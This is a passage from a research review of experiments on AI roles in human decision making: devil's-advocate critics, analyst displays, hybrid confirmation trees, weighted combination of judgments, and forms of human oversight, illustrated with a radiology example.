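Ma and colleagues had people sort short news items with help from an AI that acted as a devil's advocate, acted as an analyst, or gave ordinary recommendations. The AI used a classifier that was either 90% or 65% accurate. People alone sorted about 80% of the items correctly in pilot tests, so one classifier was better than they were and the other was worse. Each combination of role and classifier had a little over 20 participants.

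| Outcome | Classifier 90% accurate | Classifier 65% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Highest with recommendations | Highest with the analyst, but significantly higher only than with the devil's advocate |
| Over-reliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with the analyst | Lower with the analyst and the devil's advocate than with recommendations |
| Under-reliance | Lowest with recommendations | Highest with the devil's advocate |

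Ma and colleagues conclude that the devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance at both levels of accuracy, while the analyst reduced both when the classifier was weak. They measured over-reliance as the share of wrong final answers on items that the classifier got wrong, and under-reliance as the same share on items it got right. Someone who chose a third, equally wrong category therefore counted as over-relying without having followed the classifier. With these definitions, the two measures determine the final error rate:

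error rate = (share of items the AI gets wrong × over-reliance) + (share it gets right × under-reliance)

The 90% classifier is wrong in 10% of cases and right in 90%, so the devil's advocate would have had to lower over-reliance by nine points to offset each point it added to under-reliance. For the 65% classifier, a little under two points would have been enough. A devil's advocate that objects indiscriminately is therefore a poor match for an accurate program, even if it makes people more critical.

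The evidence on over-reliance is also much more limited for the strong classifier, which got only two of the 20 items wrong, than for the weak one, which got seven wrong. A confusing phrase in one of those two items could have produced the difference between the roles.

People without AI help were correct about four times in five, so participants in the devil's advocate condition often had to defend a correct answer, sometimes one that matched the classifier's prediction.

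The devil's advocate and the analyst may reduce over-reliance partly because they don't show people the AI's answer. Ma and colleagues suggest this explanation for the weak classifier, whose wrong predictions participants in these conditions never saw directly. That would be a benefit, but it would not mean that people had become better at spotting bad advice. More encouragingly, both roles also seemed to help on items that the participant and the weak classifier had both got wrong. An AI reviewer raises no objection when it has made the same mistake as the person. Ma and colleagues did not test this difference statistically, because dividing the answers this way left too few in each category.

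Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, however accurate the classifier was. When the classifier was weak, they preferred the analyst, which also left them feeling most free to decide for themselves. Ma and colleagues propose, but did not test, giving a recommendation when the AI is confident and analysis when it isn't. This would work only if the AI's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy.

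### Objecting in a group

A devil's advocate in a group may face several people who already agree. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 350 people in 120 small groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Group members first answered alone, then saw a prediction from an AI called RiskComp, discussed the case by text and gave final answers. The majority answer became the group's decision.

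In four of the five conditions, the language model GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate, opposing either the group's initial majority or RiskComp's prediction. For each target, a static version posted three short criticisms at the start of the discussion, and an interactive version responded throughout. The interactive version classified each message as analysis of the case, a question or neither. If a message was analysis that supported the position the model opposed, the model challenged it.

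One static message read, "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" This was a good question because the researchers had deliberately trained RiskComp without any Black defendants who had fewer than ten prior offences. It was right in only 37.5% of the experiment's cases involving such defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. GPT-3.5, however, had no information about this training, so it could raise the possibility of bias but could not tell the group which predictions to doubt.

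Groups with the interactive advocate that challenged RiskComp were more accurate than groups without an advocate, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). For a yes/no case that 50% to 80% of groups get right, this is a difference of about 5 to 7 percentage points. The evidence is weak because Chiang and colleagues compared four advocates with the control group on three outcomes, and twelve such comparisons would produce an average of 0.6 significant results by chance.

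None of the advocates significantly reduced acceptance of RiskComp's wrong predictions. The gain in accuracy came mainly from cases similar to RiskComp's training data, so the groups got little help where RiskComp was least reliable. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the language model details of the training data, which might help it target its objections.

Challenging the majority had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The arguments may have been unconvincing, or they may have made people less confident and less willing to talk. Discussions were shorter when the interactive advocate opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp.

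According to the chat logs, some groups stopped listening to GPT-3.5 because it repeated arguments and kept asking about facts that were not in the defendants' profiles. One participant wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." A current model would probably repeat itself less, but it would still need to make relevant points about each case.

The groups whose interactive advocate challenged RiskComp were the most accurate, but they rated their own performance lowest. They also wrote about 200 more words than the control groups and found their teammates' information less useful. A hospital that chose among these designs based on staff preference might reject the most accurate one.

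### Questioning the person's reasons

An objection may be more useful if it addresses a person's own reasons. In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) built a system that looks for weak points in a person's argument. They tested it with 402 people recruited online. Participants used eight features of a house to predict whether it had sold for less than $100,000, between $100,000 and $200,000, or more than $200,000.

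The person chooses a price band, ticks the features that support it and states how confident they are. A statistical model then calculates the probability of that band from the ticked features alone, averaging over possible values of the others. To find an omission, it adds one unticked feature at a time and measures the change:

change = P(chosen band, given ticked features and the new one) − P(chosen band, given ticked features)

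The system points out any omission that raises or lowers the probability by more than four percentage points. It also removes ticked features one at a time to find any that count against the person's conclusion, and looks for the strongest argument for a different band.

For example, someone might predict a high price because the house is large and has two fireplaces. The model might give that prediction a 60% probability based on those features, but 45% once it includes the poor kitchen. The system would first prompt the person to say how the kitchen changes their own confidence, then show the model's 15-point drop and a comparison with past sales. The person can revise the prediction, the reasons or both, but never sees which price band the model predicts.

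People who received ordinary recommendations followed 67% of the model's wrong predictions and rejected 20% of its right ones. People who received critiques followed 54% of the wrong predictions and rejected 28% of the right ones. The model was right on eight of the ten assisted houses, so the critiques led each person, on average, to accept 0.25 fewer wrong predictions and reject 0.63 more right ones. Tian and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the critique group and any other group, including people who worked without AI.

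The critiques also took more effort than recommendations. Of the 102 people in the critique group who gave a usable answer, 75 said they would have preferred a plain recommendation. Some wrote that the system gave them too much information or made them doubt themselves.

Over-reliance fell only among people who knew something about housing markets, were very familiar with AI, or had a university degree. They may have been better able to interpret changes in probability. This could be promising for specialists, but the finding is tentative because the researchers divided the participants in several ways, and only 93 people across all four groups were very familiar with AI. A hospital would need to see the pattern confirmed in a trial with radiologists before relying on it.

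### Objecting only at certain moments

If constant objections risk making people reject too much correct advice, an AI could object only when people are likely to be uncritical. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea in *Adjust for Trust* with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

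Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses when these differed from their own. Of these diagnoses, they accepted 26% of the wrong ones when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the right ones when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the main test, the AI added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong whenever the participant's last trust rating was above 8. For instance, it might suggest bronchitis and then mention a circumstance that would point to a different diagnosis. GPT-4o wrote these counter-explanations in advance.

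When trust was high, the counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and the AI, and improved final accuracy by 8% to 20%. The sum of over-reliance and under-reliance fell by 19% to 36%, which suggests that people did not reject more correct answers as a result. No other devil's advocate described here did as well on both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Showing counter-explanations on every problem was less helpful. When an overconfident AI assisted with the science questions, people with high trust did worse with constant counter-explanations than with none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people examine the explanations less closely when they always appear.

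One reason for caution is that each condition had only 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Another is that the main comparison covers only moments when participants reported high trust, and the counter-explanations may have changed who reported it and when. On the science questions, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering also reduced over-reliance, so some of the benefit of counter-explanations may come from the interruption itself. The researchers report that their findings also held when a real language model replaced the simulated AI.

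Deciding when an AI should object would be difficult in a hospital. Participants rated their trust after every problem, just after learning who had been right, but a radiologist may wait months to find out whether a shadow was cancer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough.

People can also decide for themselves when to get a second opinion. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, second opinions reduced over-reliance without raising under-reliance only when people had requested them and the opinions mostly agreed with the AI. However, people ask for another opinion when they have doubts, whereas Srinivasan and Thomason's system objects when a trust rating suggests they have too few. A request button would therefore miss many of the people that a high-trust rule is meant to catch.

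### Assigned and sincere dissent

Research by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues in 2001, which Chiang and colleagues cite, found that people assigned to play devil's advocate are less effective than people who sincerely hold the minority view. Whether this is also true of an AI depends on why assigned dissent is less effective.

People playing devil's advocate may argue badly for a position they don't believe, or soften their criticism for fear that the group will reject them. A language model may avoid the first problem because it can write a strong argument for either side without believing it, although GPT-3.5's repetitive objections show that an AI can argue badly for other reasons. An AI also has no standing in the group to lose, which is one reason Chiang and colleagues wanted to give it the role.

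However, listeners may discount an objection because they know that someone assigned it, whether it comes from a person or an AI. The discount is reasonable because a devil's advocate would object whether or not the answer was right. In the earlier example, where the person is right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, an objection from an AI reviewer lowers the chance that the person's answer is right from 75% to 35%. If the AI is a devil's advocate, the chance stays at 75% until the person considers the content of the objection.

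Better writing cannot remove this difference. Hiding the fact that the AI was told to object could make its objections more persuasive, but people would then abandon right answers too readily, and would have good reason to distrust it once they found out. It would be more honest for the AI to indicate how strong the case against an answer is, so that people can tell a serious objection from a routine one.

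The experiments give only indirect evidence about how much people discount objections that an AI has been assigned to make. Chiang and colleagues told participants beforehand that a language model would act as devil's advocate, and its objections to the majority had little effect. People may have discounted the objections because of the role, or the arguments may have been weak. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, counter-explanations helped less when they were always shown. This is also consistent with discounting, since an objection that appears every time gives people little information about the case at hand.

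The main obstacle does not seem to be that the second opinion comes from an AI, since Lu and colleagues found the same trade-off whether they attributed the opinion to a person or to another model. To test the role's effect directly, researchers would need to show all participants the same objection, telling half that the AI had to object and half that it had reached a different conclusion. None of these experiments made that comparison.

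### Evidence without a verdict

In principle, an AI analyst avoids insincere objections because it doesn't take a side. In the analyst condition of Tian and colleagues' house-price experiment, the screen listed evidence for and against each price band without showing the model's prediction. Both this display and ordinary recommendations made people more accurate than without AI.

People with the analyst display switched to the model's hidden answer in 39% of disagreements, nearly as often as people who could see it (41%). The lists came from the same model, so they probably favoured whichever band it predicted. This kind of analyst can pass on the model's mistakes almost as easily as an advisor can. A hospital should check for this by measuring what people do when the model is wrong, even if they never see its answer.

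An analyst can also just point out what deserves attention. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. They played full games with an *action signal*, an *attention signal* or no help. At certain critical moments, the action signal showed them the best move, while the attention signal indicated only that the moment was important.

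Both signals improved play overall. Action signals improved the immediate move more, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the following moves, when they had no help. After attention signals, they played the following moves better. The researchers call the decline after action signals the "uncharted waters" effect. They think players who received the answer stopped following the position closely and were unprepared when the help ended.

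The recommended moves may also have led to positions that were harder to play. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) that an optimal action assumes optimal follow-up, which people may fail to carry out. A player who sacrifices a knight on the AI's advice may not see the sequence that justifies the sacrifice. Slower play and more mistakes would fit either explanation. Comparing these players with others who found the same move after an attention signal would help to separate the explanations, because both groups would face the same position, but those who found the move themselves might be stronger players.

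In either case, a hospital that measures only the decision the AI helped with can miss a problem that appears later. Such a problem may arise when a doctor follows a recommended treatment without knowing what to do if the patient reacts badly. The chess experiment provides much less evidence about over-reliance, because the AI's moves were so accurate that players had few chances to accept a bad one.

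People also need enough skill to find the answer from an attention signal. For expert players, attention signals provided more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, but weaker players gained less from them. Likewise, a mark beside a faint shadow could be enough for an experienced radiologist but leave a trainee unsure how to interpret it.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical providers to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated emergency cases needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. For some cases, participants had no AI support. For others, they had a display that gathered the patient's information, and for the rest, the same display with a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made some of its recommendations wrong.

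Participants were more likely to decide correctly when the AI gave them information and a recommendation than when they had no support. Information alone did not significantly improve accuracy, but it was not significantly worse than information with a recommendation either, so the experiment does not show how much the recommendation added. Neither kind of support slowed decisions.

Many participants had already reached an initial decision by the time the recommendation appeared, so it often served as a check on that decision. Some liked this, while others thought the recommendations lacked nuance and could bias them. Timing the recommendation would also be harder in a real emergency, because information keeps arriving. An early recommendation may rest on too little information, and a late one may come after the team has acted.

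Withholding the AI's verdict might also help people learn. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on nutrition in which people who saw only an AI's explanations learned more than those who had no AI, while those who received recommendations after making their own decision learned nothing. Tian and colleagues tested people on five houses before they assessed ten with the AI's help and on five more afterward, and found no significant difference in learning between recommendations, the analyst display and critiques. Ten assisted houses may have been too few for people to learn much, so a hospital that wants to train junior radiologists with an analyst display would have to test them without it after months of use to see whether they had learned.

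## Combining independent human and AI judgments

A radiologist who never sees an AI's answer can't be misled by it or wrongly dismiss it. When the AI is an independent second judge, the difficulty is choosing a rule for combining the two answers if they disagree.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge a case independently, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and that answer is final. On a yes/no question, the second person must side with one of the other two, so the result matches a majority vote of the three. Two people must therefore independently reach the opposite answer to overrule the AI.

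Berger and colleagues work out its accuracy by assuming that all errors are unrelated and that both people have the same accuracy, pH. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if they disagree and the second person is right:

accuracy = pH·pAI + pH²(1 − pAI) + (1 − pH)pAI·pH

The second term covers cases where only the AI was wrong, and the third covers cases where only the first person was wrong. If people are right 75% of the time and the AI 85%, the three terms are 63.75%, 8.4% and 15.9%, which add up to 88.1%. That would be complementarity, because the combination is more accurate than either a person or the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagree on 32.5% of films, and a second person reads those, so 100 films take about 133 human readings.

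A majority vote of three people would be right 84.4% of the time in the same case. It would take about 238 readings per 100 films, even if the third person read only the films on which the first two disagreed.

The tree doesn't always improve on the AI. It gains when two people correctly outvote a wrong AI and loses when they wrongly outvote a right one, so it is better than the AI alone only if

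pH²(1 − pAI) > (1 − pH)²pAI

If people are right 75% of the time, combining their judgments with an AI's is more accurate than using the AI alone only when the AI is less than 90% accurate. Above that, the AI would do better without them.

### Results from ten datasets

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the advisor role in ten datasets from earlier experiments, which contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Dermatologists had judged skin lesions, endoscopists had judged growths in the bowel, and laypeople had judged online reviews, news headlines, deepfake videos and the chance that offenders would be rearrested. For each case, the researchers applied the tree to the AI's answer and the answers of every possible pair of people who had judged the case without help. They then compared the results with the answers of people who had received the AI's advice.

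The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It depends heavily on the rearrest predictions, which made up more than half of the cases and had a gain of 5.8 points. The simple average of the ten gains is 3.4 points, and in four datasets the interval for the gain included zero.

The tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases according to the main text, but the lowest figure in a supplementary table is 20%, for expert endoscopists.

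When the AI disagreed with them, advised people accepted 34% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. In the tree, a second person broke the tie, siding with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. The tree was still more accurate, even though its tie-breakers accepted wrong answers more often, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

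Berger and colleagues attribute the advisor role's weaker results to people's difficulty telling right advice from wrong and to their reluctance to accept advice. The average rates suggest that reluctance matters more. Tie-breakers' rates correspond to a d′ (discrimination) of 0.48 and a c (bias against accepting) of −0.31, compared with 0.43 and 0.63 for advised people. The tree was hardly better at separating right AI answers from wrong ones, but it accepted many more of both. This was because tie-breakers had no earlier answer of their own to defend, not because they trusted the AI more, since they had not seen its answer.

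If people given AI advice accepted it as often as the tree does, a hospital might get most of the tree's benefit without a second reader. In the worked case, people with a d′ of 0.43 who accepted 53% of wrong advice would accept 69% of right advice and reach 83.8% accuracy. The tree reaches 84.1% with the observed tie-breaker rates.

Results from the hotel-review dataset, where the AI was far more accurate than the people, show that this may be possible. There, the tree was 6.6 points more accurate than plain advice, but 6 points less accurate than advice that came with a statement of the AI's accuracy. On the other datasets, the tree was usually at least as accurate as advice with explanations. Across 16 conditions, it was more accurate in 11, similar in two and less accurate in three, all with hotel reviews. However, in three of those 11, the display explained the AI's reasoning without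 showing its answer, so these three results are not evidence against the advisor role.

### Why the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that tie-breakers are right as often on disputed cases as on other cases. The table compares this assumption with the observed rates.

| First person | AI | Share of cases | Tie-breaker right, by the formula | Tie-breaker right, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
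| Right | Right | 63.75% | Not needed | Not needed |
| Right | Wrong | 11.25% | 75% | 47% |
| Wrong | Right | 21.25% | 75% | 71% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.75% | Not asked | Not asked |
| **Final accuracy** | | | **88.1%** | **84.1%** |

With the observed rates, the tree is still about 4 points better than the advisor role's 80.0%, but slightly worse than the AI alone. The comparison is rough because the observed rates come from tasks with many different levels of accuracy.

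Tie-breakers did worst where the AI was wrong because their errors were correlated with its errors. Two judges have *correlated errors* if one is more likely to be wrong on the cases that the other gets wrong. This can happen even if they don't communicate. For example, a harmless scar that looks like a tumour can mislead a program and two radiologists, all working independently.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 80 of 100 films are clear and 20 are deceptive. On clear films, each radiologist is right 85% of the time and the program 95%. On deceptive films, the figures are 35% and 45%. Overall, the radiologists are still right 75% of the time and the program 85%. But tie-breakers are now right in only 58% of the disagreements where the program is wrong, and 68% of those where it is right. The tree's accuracy falls from 88.1% to 83.7%.

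Correlated errors also make agreement weaker evidence that a reading is correct. In this example, the first radiologist and the program are both wrong on nearly 8% of films, about twice the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. The tree never sends these films to a second person. A hospital using it should have someone recheck a random sample of the films on which the first radiologist and the program agreed.

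Real data show the same problem. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with a three-person majority vote in six datasets on skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and world events. In every dataset, people agreed with each other and with the AI more often than chance would produce, as measured by Cohen's kappa. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than the majority vote and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone in all six datasets.

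In five of those datasets, people's answers correlated more strongly with each other's than with the AI's. This explains how the tree could do better than a human majority but worse than the AI. Replacing one of three people with an AI makes the votes more varied, but two people who make the same mistake can still outvote the AI.

Replacing the human tie-breaker with a second AI would be cheaper, but two AIs may share more errors than a person and an AI do. On questions about AI safety, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and a language model, and 0.60 between two language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that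 got a question wrong mostly chose the same wrong answer. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

### What the tree costs and where it fails

Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had given without the AI's help in earlier experiments, so nobody in the ten datasets worked in a confirmation tree. In a hospital, the first radiologist might take less care knowing that a colleague will settle disagreements, and the tie-breaker might take more care knowing that the case was disputed. If the tie-breaker could also see the program's answer, they would be receiving advice, and the observed rates might no longer apply. A trial would have to measure these effects, and the hospital should hide both earlier answers from the tie-breaker.

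The main drawback is the extra work for the second person. In the worked case, the tree needs about 33 extra readings per 100 films and, with the observed rates, prevents about four errors that would occur with an advisor, or roughly one error for every eight extra readings. That work may be worthwhile to prevent a missed cancer but not a misfiled news item. A department where two people already read every film would, by contrast, save work.

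The tree's accuracy also depends more on the AI's quality than the accuracy of advised people does. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. If a hospital's program got worse after a change of scanner, the hospital would pass on more of the program's mistakes with the tree than with the program as an advisor. But it could detect the problem by comparing how often tie-breakers side with the program from month to month.

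The tree can lose its advantage if the tie-breaker is weak. In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without AI, Berger and colleagues sorted them into three groups by their accuracy without AI. With a tie-breaker from the weakest group, the tree was 1 to 3 points less accurate than giving the first person advice. With one from the strongest group, it was about 6 to 17 points more accurate, and the gain was largest when the first person was from the weakest group. A hospital with a few excellent radiologists should therefore use them as tie-breakers.

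Most programs produce a probability, and the hospital can adjust which errors the tree makes by choosing the cut-off above which a film counts as suspicious. *The hybrid confirmation tree* describes the two extremes. If the program labels every film suspicious, a film is cleared only when two people call it normal. If it labels every film normal, a patient is recalled only when two people call the film suspicious. A hospital that fears missed cancers more than unnecessary scans can choose a lower cut-off.

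### Weighting the two judgments

Statistical methods can settle a disagreement between a person and an AI without a second person, by estimating which of the two judges is more likely to be right about a given case. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, did this with distorted photographs that 145 people and five image classifiers had sorted into 16 categories. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the classifiers gave a probability for every category. From photographs with known answers, the researchers estimated how informative each judge's confidence was, which mistakes each tended to make and how strongly the two were correlated. They then calculated the most probable category for new photographs.

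Using confidence made the combined answer more accurate. On the most distorted photographs, it was right 63.6% of the time when the method used neither the human's nor the AI's confidence and did not correct for their typical mistakes, and 74.8% of the time when it used all of this information. The human confidence ratings helped even though they had only three levels, so a hospital that records only "normal" or "suspicious" misses useful evidence that it could collect with one more click.

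Steyvers and colleagues also found that a person and a classifier were less strongly correlated (about 0.4) than two people (about 0.7) or two classifiers (0.65 to 0.75). An AI could therefore be a better partner than a second person even if it was less accurate. But a human–AI pair outperformed both two people and two classifiers only when the person and the classifier were similarly accurate, because a much weaker partner adds little.

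Combining judgments may work better on open-ended questions than on yes/no questions, because two judges who are both wrong on a yes/no question always give the same answer. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined diagnoses from physicians and five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 2,133 written cases. Each diagnosis earned points for its rank on a judge's list, weighted by that judge's past accuracy. A physician and a model together did better than either alone. When the right diagnosis was missing from a model's list, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Physicians and models also made different mistakes, so a wrong diagnosis was less likely than the right one to collect points from both.

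The models date from 2023 and 2024. The best of them gained least from a physician's input, so more accurate models might gain even less. Zöller and colleagues also think their figures overstate the likely benefit in clinics, because editors chose the cases partly for their educational value and may have left out common, straightforward cases.

These methods need cases with known answers to set the weights, and a hospital would have to reset the weights whenever it updated its program. The tree needs such cases only to choose a cut-off, and its final answer always matches that of someone who judged the case. A hospital could start with the tree. Once biopsies or follow-up scans had settled the disputed films, it could use them to learn when to give the program more weight than the radiologist. It would also need confirmed results for some of the films on which the two agreed, because disputed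 films alone cannot show how often both are wrong.

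## AI as decision-maker with human oversight

Berger and colleagues compared the confirmation tree with a majority vote in six datasets, and the AI alone was more accurate than either method in all six. A hospital whose program reads films more accurately than its radiologists might therefore let the program decide and have the radiologists watch for mistakes. The value of this oversight depends on what the radiologists see and what happens when they do nothing.

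### Forms of oversight

With *approval before action*, the program drafts a report and a radiologist must sign it before it goes out. With a *veto within a time limit*, the report goes out after, say, an hour unless a radiologist stops it. With *audit afterwards*, the program releases its reports immediately and a radiologist later rereads some films. With *delegation*, the radiologist and the program each decide some of the cases, and either can assign them.

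| Form | What the overseer sees | What happens if the overseer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Each proposed action | Nothing, and the work waits |
| Veto within a time limit | Each proposed action and its deadline | The action goes ahead at the deadline |
| Audit afterwards | A log or sample of completed actions | The actions stand, including the wrong ones |
| Delegation by the person | The case, without the AI's answer | The case stays with the person, undecided |
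| Delegation by the AI | Only the cases the AI passes on | Those cases wait, and the AI's decisions on the others take effect |

Approval falls between the advisor and decision-maker roles. The program is formally an advisor, because no report goes out until a radiologist signs it, but if the radiologists sign everything, the program is making the decisions in practice.

If a radiologist can veto an AI's reports but doesn't have to approve them, the reports go out unread when the radiologist is away, whereas they wait if approval is required. Which rule is better depends on whether a late report or a wrong one does more harm.

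An audit mainly measures how often an AI is wrong. Suppose a program clears 1,000 films a week, 10 of them wrongly, and a radiologist rereads a random 100. On average, the radiologist will reread one of the ten wrongly cleared films, and the other nine patients won't be told of the mistake. Over several months, the hospital would get a good estimate of the program's error rate. An audit can't undo an action such as deleting a database, but rereading films the same evening might catch a missed cancer early enough to help the patient.

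### The case for letting the AI decide

The best evidence for this role is the meta-analysis that Collins cites, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means the combination did worse.

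| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
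| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI helped people on average, but an organisation that cared only about performance would usually have done better to let either the person or the AI work alone, whichever was stronger.

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks was not statistically significant, since only 34 results came from them, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two decisions.

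Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone judged about 55% of the reviews correctly, and people with the AI about 69%, so they did worse together than the AI did alone. With the birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

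This is a good argument against always giving the final decision to less accurate people, but a much weaker one for any particular form of oversight, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. The experiments compared AI advisors with an AI working alone, and hardly any tested an AI that decides while a person watches.

Average performance can also hide the errors that matter most. In the earlier worked example, the program makes 15 errors per 100 films and a radiologist advised by the program makes 20. Suppose one of the program's 15 errors would be fatal and the advised radiologist would catch it. The advisor role would then be better if the hospital considered that error more than six times as bad as an ordinary one. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise say it may be worth including people who can prevent rare but very harmful errors, even when the AI is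 more accurate on average.

The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is of little use for predicting the result at any one hospital. The AI systems tested date from mid-2023 or earlier. If newer ones outperform people at more tasks, more decisions will fall into the category where human-AI combinations did worst.

### Dividing the cases

A hospital can have AI decide on some films and people on others. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. They showed an average gain of 0.22 over the better of the two working alone, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

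*Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019) tested delegation of single cases. In two main experiments with 902 participants in total, people and an image classifier, Google's Inception v3, sorted everyday photographs, choosing from ten possible categories for each. The classifier gave each category a score that could be read as its chance of being correct. In one arrangement, the participant could classify a photograph or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. In the other, the AI could hand photographs to the participant.

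Participants and the AI together were more accurate than the AI alone only when the AI did the delegating. Its delegation improved accuracy even when the participants were poor at the task. When participants did the delegating, they chose badly, although they showed little or no bias against using the AI. Teaching them to keep the photographs they were sure about and hand over the rest improved the results only slightly. They followed the rule consistently, but they were often wrong about which photographs they could classify. Fügener and colleagues call the ability to judge this *metaknowledge*, and they cite research suggesting that training and expertise do little to improve it.

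A hypothetical example shows why metaknowledge matters. Suppose a radiologist correctly reads 95% of the easier half of films and 55% of the harder half, or 75% overall, while a program correctly reads 85% of each half. If the radiologist keeps the easier half and hands over the rest, the combined accuracy is 90%. If the radiologist hands over the same number of films but can't tell which are easy, it is 80%, lower than the 85% the program would achieve alone.

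Now suppose the program decides only the films it is confident about and passes the rest to the radiologist. It is confident about 80 of every 100 films and right on 76 of them, but would be right on only 9 of the other 20. If the radiologist is right on 12 of those 20, together they are right on 88 of the 100, even though the radiologist is less accurate than the program overall and has read only a fifth of the films.

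Hemmer and colleagues found that people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI delegated cases to them, whether or not they knew about the delegation, according to *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of studies of people working with AI.

When an AI decides which cases to pass to a human, the results depend on how well its confidence tracks its accuracy. In the example, the program is confidently wrong on four films, and no radiologist sees them. Inception v3 was trained on the same image collection that supplied the test photographs, so its confidence scores were probably more informative than a hospital program's would be after a change of scanner. A hospital that lets a program clear some scans on its own should therefore audit a random sample of the scans the program was confident about.

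### When the AI weighs a person's advice

An AI decision-maker could also ask for a person's opinion on every case and then make the decision, which reverses the advisor role. *Human aversion?* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) tested this with ChatGPT-4. In each round, the model received two numerical predictions, along with both sources' errors and the correct answer from the previous round. It then gave a final prediction. The labels identified each source as a human or a machine-learning algorithm, or left it unidentified. The researchers ran 200 rounds for each combination and order.

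They measured the weight on each prediction by how close the final answer came to it:

weight on the human = distance from the algorithm's prediction to the final answer ÷ sum of both distances

If the human predicts 60, the algorithm predicts 40 and the model settles on 45, the human's weight is 5 ÷ 20, or 25%.

ChatGPT-4 gave human predictions 1.5 percentage points less weight than unidentified ones when both sources had made large errors, and 1.2 points less when both had made small ones. Labelling predictions as an algorithm's did not significantly reduce their weight. The reduction for human predictions was largest, at 2.5 points, when the two sources differed in accuracy and the less accurate human came second.

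The discount is real but very small. With predictions of 40 and 60, a loss of 1.5 points of weight would move the final answer by 0.3. The human label lowered the weight by a roughly constant amount, however large the previous error was. For each additional unit of error in the previous round, the weight fell by about 0.29 points for humans and 0.30 for algorithms, so the regression doesn't support Feng and colleagues' claim that the model penalised human errors more severely than algorithmic ones.

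The model's stated trust did not match its behaviour. When both sources had made large errors, its trust ratings did not differ significantly between human and unidentified sources, even though it gave the humans less weight. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists' opinions affect the model's decisions should therefore change an opinion, keep everything else the same and measure how much the decision changes.

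The direction of the effect may also depend on how the opinion is presented to the model. In Lopez and colleagues' simulations, GPT-4o received a clinician's opinion with an instruction about the case, and it often copied the clinician's harmful suggestions. ChatGPT-4 here instead had to weigh a prediction labelled "human" against a competing one.

### When the automation fails

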